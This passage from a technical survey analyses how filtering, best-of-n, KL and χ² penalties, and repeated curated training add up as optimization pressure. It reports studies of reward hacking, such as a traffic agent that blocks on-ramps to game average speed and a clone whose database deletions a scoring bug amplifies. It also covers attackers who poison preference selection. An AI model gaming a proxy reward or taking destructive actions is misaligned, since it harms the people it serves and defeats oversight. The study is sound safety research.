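The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every hypothesis with enough posterior weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

Suppose three hypotheses about the office workers remain:

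| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens receipts | 80% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Skips receipts | 20% | 29.9% | 9% | 9% |
| Deletes the database | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 0% |
| Asks for help | | | | 21% |

If the true description of the workers is in the set of hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the workers do. Any policy's KL divergence from the workers is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so a KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the workers. Limits on support and on the density ratio carry over for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the true hypothesis stays in the set with high probability if the weight required to stay is low enough, and another that requests for help become rare over time.

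Nobody has a practical way to build this imitator. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophes are possible, because all the networks might miss the same hypothesis. The imitator would also copy the demonstrators' real faults, so it would skip receipts as the workers do.

### Filtering records and filtering samples

A developer can filter recordings of real people and clone what is left, or clone everyone first and then filter the clone's outputs. These procedures look alike, but the first selects from what people did, while the second selects from what a model of them produced.

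When the developer filters real records, the quantilizer's bound applies relative to the people recorded, even though the recordings are only a sample of their behavior. A one-in-a-million catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 recordings. If it appears and survives the filter, it makes up 1% of the 100 that remain. Averaged over all the datasets the developer might have collected, its share is 1 in 100,000, which equals the bound.

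The bound doesn't cover the later cloning step, where a clone with an excess loss of only 0.01 nats per attempt could still cause a catastrophe in about 1% of attempts. But the filter has not selected for such errors, because they arise after the ranking. For example, if a clone sometimes deletes the database by mistake, ranking by the number of closed claims did not directly cause the deletions.

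Best-of-n and expert iteration filter a model's samples, which can already contain the model's errors. Suppose the clone deletes the database in 0.1% of attempts, and a bug then counts every claim as closed. All of those attempts land in the top tenth, so deletion rises to 1% of the samples kept. The filter's guarantee still holds relative to the clone, because keeping the top tenth can make a behavior at most ten times as frequent, but no worker ever deleted the database.

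### Heavy-tailed errors

The limits so far concern how often something bad happens. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty also keeps optimization directed at the intended goal depends on the tails of the score's error distribution.

The proxy reward equals the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose this probability is 1/t³. Under the base policy, an error above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million needs them only once in 100,000 attempts to add the same 10 points, and its KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats.

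The more extreme the errors in the proxy reward, the less KL divergence a policy needs to raise that reward by a given amount. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy. These policies are nearly identical to the base, so their true reward is about the same. In this case the exponentially weighted distribution doesn't exist, because its normalizing constant is infinite for every β.

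If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, the true reward of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty shrinks.

Kwa and colleagues find the same divide for hard thresholds, which work like outcome filters. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects only for error, and the average true reward falls back to the base's. The quantilizer's bound still holds in that case, but it only limits harm and can't make the selection useful.

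Kwa and colleagues also tested reward models for chatbots. Scores from two such models looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, with one ambiguous result on random text. A search for text that a 7-billion-parameter reward model overrated found a highest score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That text was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those models, but they are weaker evidence about independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate, or about rewards from other sources, such as money or page views.

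A developer can avoid the heavy-tailed problem by using a bounded score. Filters that rank attempts do this automatically. If a filter keeps the top tenth, an attempt that reports a million closed claims counts no more than any other attempt it keeps.

### Chi-squared penalties

A limit on the χ² divergence falls between the KL limit and the density-ratio limit. In the heavy-tailed example, adding 10 points through errors above 1,000 produces a χ² divergence of about 100,000, and adding them through errors above a million produces one of about 100 million. Unlike the KL divergence, the χ² divergence increases when the same gain comes from more extreme errors.

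A penalty on χ² also changes the form of the best policy. If a developer maximizes expected reward minus (β/2)χ², the best density ratio is 1 + (r(x) − λ)/β, or zero where this is negative, with λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. The ratio grows linearly with reward, whereas a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially. For rewards between 0 and R it can't exceed 1 + R/β. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a similar limit, up to a constant factor, for a penalty that combines χ² with KL. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the linear formula gives 11, while a KL penalty allows about 22,000. (Success conditioning, which Russo showed to obey a χ² limit, has linear ratios too.)

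Huang and colleagues favor χ² because it measures how far one can trust a reward model away from its training data. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base distribution is 0.1, its average error under the new policy is at most 0.1 × √(1 + χ²). For the best-tenth filter, χ² is 9, so the bound is 0.32. No KL limit gives such a bound, because a policy can stay close in KL and still concentrate on the few outputs where the reward model is badly wrong.

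Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about the true reward. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1−r²)χ²)) / r.

This holds because the standardized proxy equals r times the standardized true reward plus a remainder with variance 1−r². Changing the policy can shift the remainder's mean by at most √((1−r²)χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

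We can apply this bound to the filters from earlier sections if we assume normally distributed scores and treat each whole attempt as a single action. When the filter keeps the best half of attempts, the bound rules out a loss of true reward if the correlation is above 0.60. The correlation must exceed 0.81 for the best tenth and 0.96 for the best hundredth.

For tasks with many steps, the theorem applies to the χ² divergence between how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Penalizing only the change in action probabilities isn't enough, because small changes can add up over many steps and lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five settings where an unpenalized agent hacks its proxy. One is a traffic simulation in which the proxy is average speed, and the agent raises it by blocking the on-ramps. The table gives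 the median true reward over five runs.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 6.86 |
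| χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. In the glucose task, what the penalty measured mattered far more than whether it used KL or χ². The advantage of χ² over KL was small except in the gridworld, and in the pandemic task a KL penalty on situations alone did best, at −10.24. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its result on the true reward, which a developer outside a simulation can't observe. χ² penalties tended to be less sensitive to that choice.

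## How selection accumulates across data, training and use

A developer can apply selection when choosing demonstrations, when fine-tuning a model on its own best outputs, and when the finished model answers a question. Each stage starts from the distribution the previous one produced, so several mild stages can add up to strong selection.

### Stages that use the same score

Assume for now that every model copies its training data perfectly.

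If a developer keeps the best tenth of the attempts and then the best fifth of those, the best fiftieth remains. The density ratios of 10 and 5 multiply to 50, and the divergences of 2.30 and 1.61 nats add up to 3.91. But applying the same fixed pass mark again changes nothing if the model perfectly imitates the attempts that passed. All of its new attempts will pass too, as long as an attempt's content determines whether it passes.

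For best-of-n, the chance that the winner ranks below u is uⁿ. If the developer then draws m of these winners and keeps the best, the chance that all m rank below u is uⁿᵐ. Best-of-n followed by best-of-m is therefore the same as best-of-nm. Its divergence is ln(nm) − (nm−1)/(nm), which exceeds the sum of the two separate divergences by

(1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/m).

For n = 4 and m = 16, the combined divergence is 3.17 nats, while the two stages' separate divergences sum to 2.47. This gap is always less than one nat for two stages, but it grows with more stages. If each round is compared only with the one before, ten rounds of best-of-2 add 0.19 nats each, or 1.93 in total. But together they are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which is 5.93 nats from the starting distribution.

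Two stages of exponential weighting multiply probabilities by exp(reward/β₁ + reward/β₂), so the values of 1/β add. If rewards are normally distributed, the divergence from the original distribution grows with the square of this sum. When β in each stage equals the rewards' standard deviation, σ, the divergence is 0.5 nats after one stage, 2 after two and 50 after ten.

### Why the total can exceed the sum

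Write b for the base distribution, p₁ for the distribution after the first stage and p₂ for the distribution after the second. The log ratio of p₂ to b is the log ratio of p₂ to p₁ plus that of p₁ to b. Averaging over p₂ gives

KL(p₂‖b) = KL(p₂‖p₁) + E_p₂[log(p₁/b)].

The last term would equal the first stage's own divergence if the average were over p₁. It is larger than that divergence when the second stage favors attempts that the first stage had already made more likely, as happens when both stages use the same score.

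If the first stage is a filter, the divergences add, because a filter gives every survivor the same density ratio. The order of the stages can matter. Keeping the best tenth and then running best-of-4 adds 2.94 nats, while running best-of-4 first and then keeping the best tenth of the winners adds 3.65 nats. The largest density ratio is 40 in both cases.

If the two scores are independent under the base distribution, selecting on the second leaves the last term unchanged and the divergences add. If the scores are partly correlated, the total falls between those for independent and identical scores. For two exponential stages with normally distributed scores and β = σ at each stage, the total is 1 + ρ nats, where ρ is the correlation between the scores. The total is therefore 2 nats for identical scores, 1 for independent scores and 0 if the second score is the negative of the first.

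The largest density ratio over the whole sequence of stages can't exceed the product of the largest ratios at each stage, whatever the scores or their order. The quantilizer's bound on expected cost therefore still holds after any number of stages, though it weakens with each one.

### A three-stage pipeline

Suppose the claims office trains a model to imitate the best tenth of its recorded attempts. It then samples four attempts from the model for each batch of claims and fine-tunes the model on the best one. In use, the system makes 16 attempts at each batch and submits the best one. All three stages rank attempts by the number of claims closed.

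| Stage | KL from the previous stage (nats) | KL from the workers (nats) | Largest density ratio to the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone the best tenth | 2.30 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Fine-tune on best-of-4 | 0.64 | 2.94 | 40 |
| Answer with best-of-16 | 1.84 | 5.48 | 640 |

The stages measured separately add up to 4.77 nats before rounding, but the whole pipeline adds 5.48. The pipeline is almost the same as drawing 640 attempts from the workers and keeping the best, which adds 5.46 nats. If scores are normally distributed, the average result is about 3.1σ above the workers' mean, compared with 1.75σ after the first filter alone. A catastrophe that happens in one in a million of the workers' attempts could happen in as many as 1 in 1,560 of the pipeline's results.

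If the three stages used independent scores, the total would be 4.77 nats, but the limit on the density ratio would still be 640. An auditor who compared the submitted attempts only with the fine-tuned model would find 1.84 nats.

Restarting each round of fine-tuning from the original model's weights, as *CUA-Master* does, doesn't remove the effect of selection in earlier rounds. A model that perfectly imitates its training data depends only on that data, which came from a model that earlier rounds had already shaped.

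### Repeated best-of-n in a language model

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) builds on the rule for best-of-n. It trains a language model to produce in one try what best-of-n would have selected. The iterative version repeatedly trains the model toward the best-of-2 or best-of-4 of a recent copy of itself, instead of using a large n. M rounds of best-of-n should then equal one round of best-of-nᴹ.

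They tested this on summarizing news articles. Runs that aimed at a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 stopped improving, with the smallest n leveling off first, while the iterative runs kept raising the reward. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, both kinds of run produced summaries of about the same reward rank, as the rule predicts. In a later version based on best-of-2, which DeepMind used for its Gemma 1.1 models, the divergence of a 7-billion-parameter model grew steadily throughout training. Repeating best-of-2 exactly would also increase the divergence nearly steadily, by about 0.69 nats per round after the first few rounds.

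Sessa and colleagues see an advantage in not having to choose n in advance. But the total amount of selection then depends on when someone stops the training, and it can't be read from the code, where n would appear only as 2.

### Training on the outputs that people pick

Users of image generators also select outputs, often without intending to train anything. Midjourney shows four images for each prompt, and a user can ask for a larger version of one. The JourneyDB dataset contains these enlarged images, which developers can use to train other models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when this cycle of generation, selection and training repeats.

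In their setup, the current model produces K outputs and a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward). The next model trains on the picks. This is soft best-of-n with β = 1, followed by cloning. If the copying is perfect, each round multiplies the probability of an output x by

H(x) = E[K exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + S)],

where S is the sum of exp(reward) over the other K − 1 outputs on offer, and the average is over what those might be. As with any rule that returns one of K draws, H(x) can't exceed K. With four images to choose from, no image becomes more than 4 times as common in one round or 1,024 times as common in five.

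As K grows, each round approaches exponential weighting, so after t rounds each output's original probability is weighted by exp(t × r(x)). The resulting distribution is the solution to KL-penalized reward maximization with β = 1/t, which means the effective penalty for leaving the original distribution shrinks with every generation of models. Developers never need to see a reward function, because users' choices supply it.

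The equivalence holds only in the limit of large K, and four images are far from that limit. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the large-K formula gives 50 nats after ten rounds, but picking among four images can produce at most 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9 nats.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the process converges for any K of at least 2, provided the reward has an upper limit. In each round, the average of exp(reward) rises by at least (K−1)/K times the variance of exp(reward), divided by its maximum. The average cannot exceed that maximum, so the variance shrinks to zero as the outputs' rewards converge to a single value. If a share s of the original outputs has the highest reward, the process converges to those outputs alone, in their original proportions. The users' choices then have the same effect as an outcome filter that keeps a fraction s of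 the original outputs. If one image in 1,000 has the highest reward, the final divergence is 6.9 nats.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs divided equally among ten classes. In each round, a model trained on the collection generated 50,000 images, and simulated users kept 2,500 for the next round of training. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the model was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds.

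In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whichever class it chose. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became more and more uneven. Users who only wanted clear pictures could change the subject matter in the same way.

### Adding real data in every round

Selection accumulates much less if every training set also contains data from the original distribution. Let c be the share of picked outputs in each training set, with the rest coming from the original distribution. If no output is more than R times as likely as it was originally, then after the next round none is more than (1 − c) + cKR times as likely. As long as c is below 1/K, the ratio can never exceed

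(1 − c)/(1 − cK),

no matter how many rounds follow. This is a bound that Ferbach and colleagues prove, written in terms of the share of picked data. If picks among four images make up a fifth of the training data, the limit is 4, so the KL divergence can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Their proof also shows that the average of exp(reward) stays above its original level, so the process still selects for what users like.

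However, the theorem gives a limit only when the share of picked data is below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates users choose from. With 16 candidates, the share must be below 6.25%.

In the CIFAR-10 test with classifier confidence as the reward, when images picked by simulated users made up one third of the training mix, the classes stayed nearly balanced and the average reward rose, then leveled off. If the users compared more than two images at a time, one third exceeds the theorem's limit, so the process was more stable than the proof guarantees.

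### Hostile users and changing tastes

Some of the people who choose among a model's outputs may want to damage the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to choose badly on a competitor's platform. They show that the effect depends on the covariance between exp(reward) for honest users and exp(reward) for hostile users. The reward for honest users still rises if the covariance is positive, but hostile choices can cancel or reverse the improvement if it is negative.

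Their CIFAR-10 users preferred the classes in order, with airplanes first. An attacker could reverse the preferences in 20% of the comparisons between images. When the attacker chose those comparisons carefully, the model ended up producing mostly the classes that users liked least. Reversing 20% at random did much less harm, and the model still produced a reasonable number of airplanes and cars. An attacker who corrupts a carefully chosen minority of comparisons can therefore determine what a process selects for.

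Wei and Zhang also added real images and concluded that this doesn't defend against the attack, because the model moved toward the real mix of classes rather than toward what users wanted. That movement is the desired result, though, when the goal is to limit drift. The density-ratio bound also holds for hostile users, because it relies only on each pick being one of K outputs.

Users' preferences can also change in response to the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' tastes shift slightly each round toward whatever the latest model produces. If the model trains only on selected outputs, any type of output with a large enough head start eventually takes over, and users come to prefer it.

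In a CIFAR-10 experiment, users who initially preferred airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant. When 90% of the images in every training set were real, the classes stayed close to balanced under either initial preference.

Wei and colleagues prove that if picked data is a small enough share of the total, the process reaches the same final state from any start. At the selection strength in their experiment, the proof requires picked images to be less than one ten-billionth of the data, but 10% was low enough in practice. The proof therefore shows that real data can stabilize the process, but not how much real data a developer needs.

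The choice of real data matters too. In one test, the goal was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each above 8% of the output. When half of the training data was an even mix of real images, all four fell to between 5.9% and 7.7%. When the real images were chosen to favor those classes, they needed to make up only a third of the training data to keep all four between 8.4% and 11.3%.

### Imperfect copying

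The composition rules assume that each model reproduces the selected distribution exactly, but real models can fail to do so. In the summarization experiments, Sessa and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on best-of-8 samples raised reward ranks less than did methods that also scored the model's own outputs during training. A pipeline that uses plain fine-tuning may therefore contain less selection than the formulas give.

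Training can also move a model without improving its score. Two runs with the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model gained the same reward, but one ended up much farther from the starting model. The runs differed in whether the copy that supplied the best-of-2 target was changed gradually or replaced every 50 steps. A KL measurement against the starting model includes this extra movement, which a calculation from the selection rules omits.

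Errors in copying are a more serious problem for safety, because every later stage can amplify them. In the earlier example, a clone deletes the database in 0.1% of attempts, and a bug scores those attempts highest. Best-of-4 and then best-of-16 selection would raise the rate to about 6.2%. If the error first appears in the fine-tuned model, only the last stage amplifies it, to 1.6%. The limit of 640 is relative to the workers, so it covers neither case.

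### Scores that differ

A company may select demonstrations by speed, fine-tuning samples by customer ratings and final answers by a reward model. Applying scores one after another multiplies their density factors, so a behavior generally has to do reasonably well on all of them to become common. Combining examples selected by different scores into one dataset averages the factors instead, so a behavior can survive even if only one score favors it. In the claims office, an accuracy filter applied after a speed filter would remove many of the attempts that skip receipts. If half the dataset came from a speed filter and half from an accuracy filter, those attempts would remain in the speed-filtered half.

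Mixing rewards helps preserve variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study selection in which each pick follows one of two rewards, chosen at random. They prove that if the rewards favor clearly different outputs, the model can settle into a stable mix of both kinds, in proportions close to how often each reward is used.

Their CIFAR-10 results include the KL divergence of the class mix from a uniform one, which can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. It was 2.27 with a single preferred class, 1.20 with two equally weighted preferences and 0.62 with five. Weights of 30% and 70% should ideally have produced a 30–70 split between two classes, with a divergence of 1.69 nats, but the measured value was 2.27, an almost complete collapse onto one class. The theory therefore seems to overstate how well a minority preference survives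 in practice.

### A base that nobody recorded

To calculate the total amount of selection, a developer has to know where it began. Large datasets gathered from the web already contain generated images. Ferbach and colleagues note that the LAION-Aesthetics datasets contain generated images chosen with a reward model trained on human ratings. A developer who trains a model on such data and treats that model as the base leaves out the earlier selection. The rejected images are usually missing, so the developer can't work out how much selection it involved.

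Selection can also reach a model through other models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyze two models that train partly on each other's outputs. They find that, under some conditions, using more human-picked data for one model eventually makes that model fit its users' preferences less well, because the change also affects the other model, whose outputs the first model then trains on. Someone with records for only one model couldn't explain the result.

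An unrecorded selection stage can add more to the total divergence than it would produce alone. Suppose that before the claims office recorded anything, its workers made four attempts at every batch and handed in only the one that closed the most claims. This is best-of-4 selection, which alone produces a divergence of 0.64 nats. Measured relative to all the workers' attempts, the three-stage pipeline has a divergence of 6.86 nats instead of 5.48, and the largest density ratio is 2,560 instead of 640. The hidden stage adds 1.39 nats because the later stages concentrate on the attempts whose probability it had raised most.

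## Experiments in simulated control and robotics

If filtering and cloning maximize the score used for selection, they should raise it about as much as reinforcement learning does. Researchers can test this in simulators, which compute the true reward exactly. Many of the tests date from 2021 and 2022, so their scores are outdated as a measure of what AI can do, but comparisons between methods trained on the same recordings are still informative.

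### Cloning the best attempts

*Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a policy that takes a desired total reward as an input and imitates recordings that earned about that much. To check whether this amounts to copying the better part of the data, the paper compares it with imitating only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the recorded steps, ranked by the total reward of the attempt they came from.

The main tests use D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Its "medium" recordings come from one partly trained policy that scores about a third as well as an expert. The "medium-replay" recordings come from an agent as it learned to reach that level, so their quality varies much more. The table gives averages over the same four tasks, where 100 is expert performance.

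| Training | Medium | Medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Clone everything | 60.7 | 18.6 |
| Clone the best 40% | 61.4 | 37.5 |
| Clone the best 25% | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| Clone the best 10% | 59.7 | 53.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| CQL | 51.9 | 35.1 |

CQL (conservative Q-learning) was a leading offline reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. It estimates the value of each action and lowers its estimates for actions that the recordings don't cover.

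Keeping the best tenth of the recordings adds 2.30 nats of optimization whether the recordings are varied or uniform, but it nearly tripled the score on the varied ones and did not improve it on the uniform ones. This fits Russo's result that the gain from selecting successes depends on how much the demonstrator's choices affected the outcome.

Filtered cloning no longer leads CQL in the results that *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) lists for version 2 of nine D4RL datasets. CQL averages 80.6 on them, and a policy cloned from the best tenth of the data averages 74.0.

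The clearest sign of optimization comes from a small puzzle in *Decision Transformer*. An agent walks through three rooms and gets a reward at the final door only if it picked up a key in the first room. The training data are random walks, and a random policy succeeds 3.1% of the time. With 10,000 walks, cloning all of them gave a success rate of 1.6%, CQL reached 13.3%, and cloning only the successful walks reached 95.1%. If 3.1% of the recorded walks succeeded, this filter added about 3.5 nats of optimization, which was enough for an agent trained on random walks to succeed almost every time.

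Filtering also has an advantage when the reward arrives late. When *Decision Transformer* moved all the reward to the end of each attempt in one set of hopping recordings, CQL's score fell from 111 to 9. The move doesn't change an attempt's total reward, so a filter on that total ranks the attempts in the same order.

Cloning only the best tenth of the data did badly on Atari games, where the training data was only 500,000 steps. On a scale where 100 is a professional player's score, it scored 2.5 at Pong and 28.5 at Breakout, while cloning all the data scored 85.2 and 138.9. The selected demonstrations were better, but there were too few of them to learn from.

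The best fraction to keep therefore varies by task, and *Decision Transformer* points out that a developer can find it only by running the trained policies. Choosing the best of several fractions this way selects by the true reward a second time, and a developer who can't safely test a bad policy can't do it.

### What the recordings must cover

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that cloning the top fraction can approach the best possible policy under three conditions:

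- The world responds almost deterministically to each action.
- Every situation has at least some minimum probability α of leading to an attempt in the top fraction.
- Enough data remains after filtering.

The bounds for top-fraction cloning are essentially the same as those for policies that, like Decision Transformer, condition on a target reward. Suppose that each step earns at most 1 point, an attempt lasts H steps, and the environment departs from its usual response to an action with probability ε. Suppose also that at least a fraction α of the recorded attempts from each starting state earn the target reward. With the right target, such a policy falls short of the best one by at most ε(1/α + 3)H². For 100 steps, α = 0.1 and ε = 1 in 10,000, this is 13 points out of a possible 100. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the bound is 130 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum score.

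One experiment shows how the coverage condition can fail even in a deterministic environment. In the recordings, a point moves at random around a plane. It receives a reward of +1 for each step in the central goal region and −1 for each step in a ring around the goal. The ring is larger than the goal, so a point that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring and ends with a negative total. Policies conditioned on high reward never learned to achieve a positive total. A filter on total reward would have the same difficulty, because it would rank most attempts that reached the goal below attempts that stayed away from the center.

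Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that algorithms using dynamic programming beat both filtered cloning and reward conditioning on most of the D4RL datasets they tested. The gap was largest in mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot has to join pieces of different recordings to reach the goal. The dynamic programming algorithms did less well on a task with only 25 human demonstrations, where one of them was highly unstable and Decision Transformer did best.

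### Filtering steps by their estimated value

A filter on single steps can do some of this joining. In *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) train one network to estimate the value of each action and another to imitate the demonstrator. In each recorded situation, they draw 100 actions from the imitator and estimate their values. They drop the step if the recorded action's estimated value falls below a chosen quantile of those 100 values, then clone the remaining steps.

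The table averages their results over nine locomotion datasets and six maze datasets from D4RL.

| Method | Locomotion | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Clone everything | 48.1 | 19.1 |
| Clone the best attempts | 73.4 | 20.7 |
| Exponential weights on steps | 76.1 | 23.9 |
| Quantile filter on steps | 78.0 | 28.7 |
| Quantile filter, repeated | | 50.4 |
| CQL | | 50.6 |
| IQL | | 63.2 |

In the repeated version, the value network learns to evaluate the new policy, the filter runs again with the updated values, and the policy trains on whatever passes. The policy is still trained only by behavior cloning on a fixed set of recordings, yet it matches CQL in the mazes. This is strong evidence that the form of the loss is a poor guide to how much optimization a system has undergone.

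The quantile controls a tradeoff between bias and variance. A stricter filter makes the policy less biased toward the demonstrator's mediocre actions, but it also leaves less data, so the result varies more from run to run. Experiments on a one-step synthetic problem, with 50 runs per setting, showed both effects, and the best quantile depended on the size of the dataset.

*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* also proves a lower bound on the improvement, equal to the gain predicted by the estimated values minus several error terms. If the filter keeps a fraction q of the actions, the penalty for errors in those estimates grows as 1/√q, which is the same factor as √(1 + χ²) in Huang and colleagues' bound for reward models. The penalty for imperfect imitation grows faster. If imitation error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, keeping the best tenth of the actions instead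 of the best half makes this penalty about 11 times larger.

The paper calls the method safe because it gives the policy no incentive to take actions outside the data, but this only limits which actions the policy takes at each step.

### Hard filters and soft weights

Nguyen and colleagues compare a filter that keeps the best tenth of attempts with a rule that keeps every attempt but gives the better ones more weight. Their base method is a policy that takes the desired average reward as an input. This policy often fails when the requested reward is higher than any in the recordings, so they also test a safeguard that trains it to respond to such requests as it would to the best recorded rewards. They average the results over nine D4RL datasets.

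| Training data | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, equal weights | 64.6 | 73.1 |
| All attempts, soft weights | 61.7 | 76.5 |
| Best tenth only | 56.5 | 71.8 |

Soft weighting scored higher than the filter in both columns, and with the safeguard it scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the information that the filter discards, which matters most when the recordings are poor. On the medium-replay datasets, their full method scored 67.0, compared with 59.7 for an ordinary clone of the best tenth of the recordings. The ordinary clone scored slightly higher on datasets that include expert attempts.

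Soft weighting can still select strongly. Nguyen and colleagues sort the attempts into 20 bins by reward and give more weight to bins that are both high-scoring and sparsely filled. The preference for sparse bins alone gives an attempt in a bin with 1% of the data about 15 times the weight of one in a bin with 30%. The largest density ratio can therefore exceed 10, the maximum under a filter that keeps the best tenth of attempts.

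In *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, the hard filter did slightly better than exponential weights. One likely reason for the difference is that a quantile filter compares each action only with others available in the same situation, while dropping whole attempts can leave a policy with no examples of some situations. Whether the remaining data still covers the task seems to matter more than whether selection is hard or soft.

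### Operators of different skill

The D4RL locomotion recordings all come from machines, which demonstrate more consistently than people do. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people control a simulated robot arm remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 successful or partly clumsy demonstrations of tasks such as placing a square nut on a peg. The benchmark, robomimic, is still in use. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for example, tests a new offline reinforcement learning method on its recordings.

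The table gives success rates on the nut task for two kinds of clone, one that acts only on the current situation and one that also remembers earlier steps.

| Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Two experienced operators (100) | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Experienced and inexperienced (200) | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Experienced and adequate (200) | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six operators (300) | 52.7% | 78.0% |

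Keeping only the two most experienced operators adds at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats, of optimization. This selection raised the success rate of the clone without memory by 6 points and lowered that of the clone with memory by 12. As in the payment-limit example, memory may help a clone keep different operators' habits apart, so it can learn from the weaker ones too. Quality still mattered when the amount of data was the same. The clone with memory reached a success rate of 84% when trained on 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator.

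Offline reinforcement learning did far worse on these recordings. With all six operators' data, CQL succeeded 0.7% of the time on the nut task, and BCQ, a similar algorithm, 14%. BCQ had beaten plain cloning by 26 points on machine-generated recordings of a simpler task, lifting a cube. So careful cloning optimized the true reward better on human data. These success rates are the best each run reached during training, which Mandlekar and colleagues found by testing every saved version in the simulator. Choosing a version without such tests lowered performance by 10% to 100%.

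### Demonstrations that a robot can't copy

A demonstration can succeed and still be a bad example for a robot. A careful person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but the spoon slips when a robot's gripper holds it the same way. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called Demo-SCORE. Every demonstration in the paper's datasets succeeded, so filtering by whether the demonstrator succeeded would remove none of them.

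Demo-SCORE first trains a policy to imitate all the demonstrations and runs several saved versions of it. A small classifier then learns to tell situations in the successful runs from those in the failures. Chen and colleagues choose among classifiers by testing them on runs from a different version, to avoid picking one that relies on a single version's quirks. The chosen classifier scores every human demonstration, and a new policy trains on those that resemble the successful runs.

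In simulation, Demo-SCORE raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points over cloning all the demonstrations. On a nut-and-peg task, the average success rate rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. Adding the robot's own successful runs to the unfiltered demonstrations, which is close to a round of expert iteration, reached only 88.2%. Demo-SCORE dropped between 16% and 67% of the nut-and-peg demonstrations, depending on the dataset, so the filter added at most 1.1 nats of optimization.

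The simulated datasets made selecting demonstrations easier than it might be elsewhere, because Chen and colleagues built them by mixing a few distinct strategies, most of them scripted. On four real-robot tasks with human demonstrations, success still rose by an average of almost 30 points, with 30 trials per policy. In a harder task, filling a cup with jellybeans and delivering it, success rose from 0% to 20%.

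Demo-SCORE is closer to reinforcement learning than filtering human demonstrations by outcome is, because the robot's own recorded successes and failures change its next policy. Ten runs from each saved version of the policy were enough to reach 92% success on the nut task. Chen and colleagues warn that the filter may reduce the range of situations familiar to the policy, and recommend using it only in the final stage of training.

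*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes the optimization more explicit by defining filtering as choosing which k demonstrations to remove to maximize the trained policy's performance. Its method, Cupid, runs the policy and estimates how strongly each demonstration influenced the return. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also ranks demonstrations by estimated influence. Its policies succeeded in 86.7% of real-robot trials, versus 56.7% for the best competing method.

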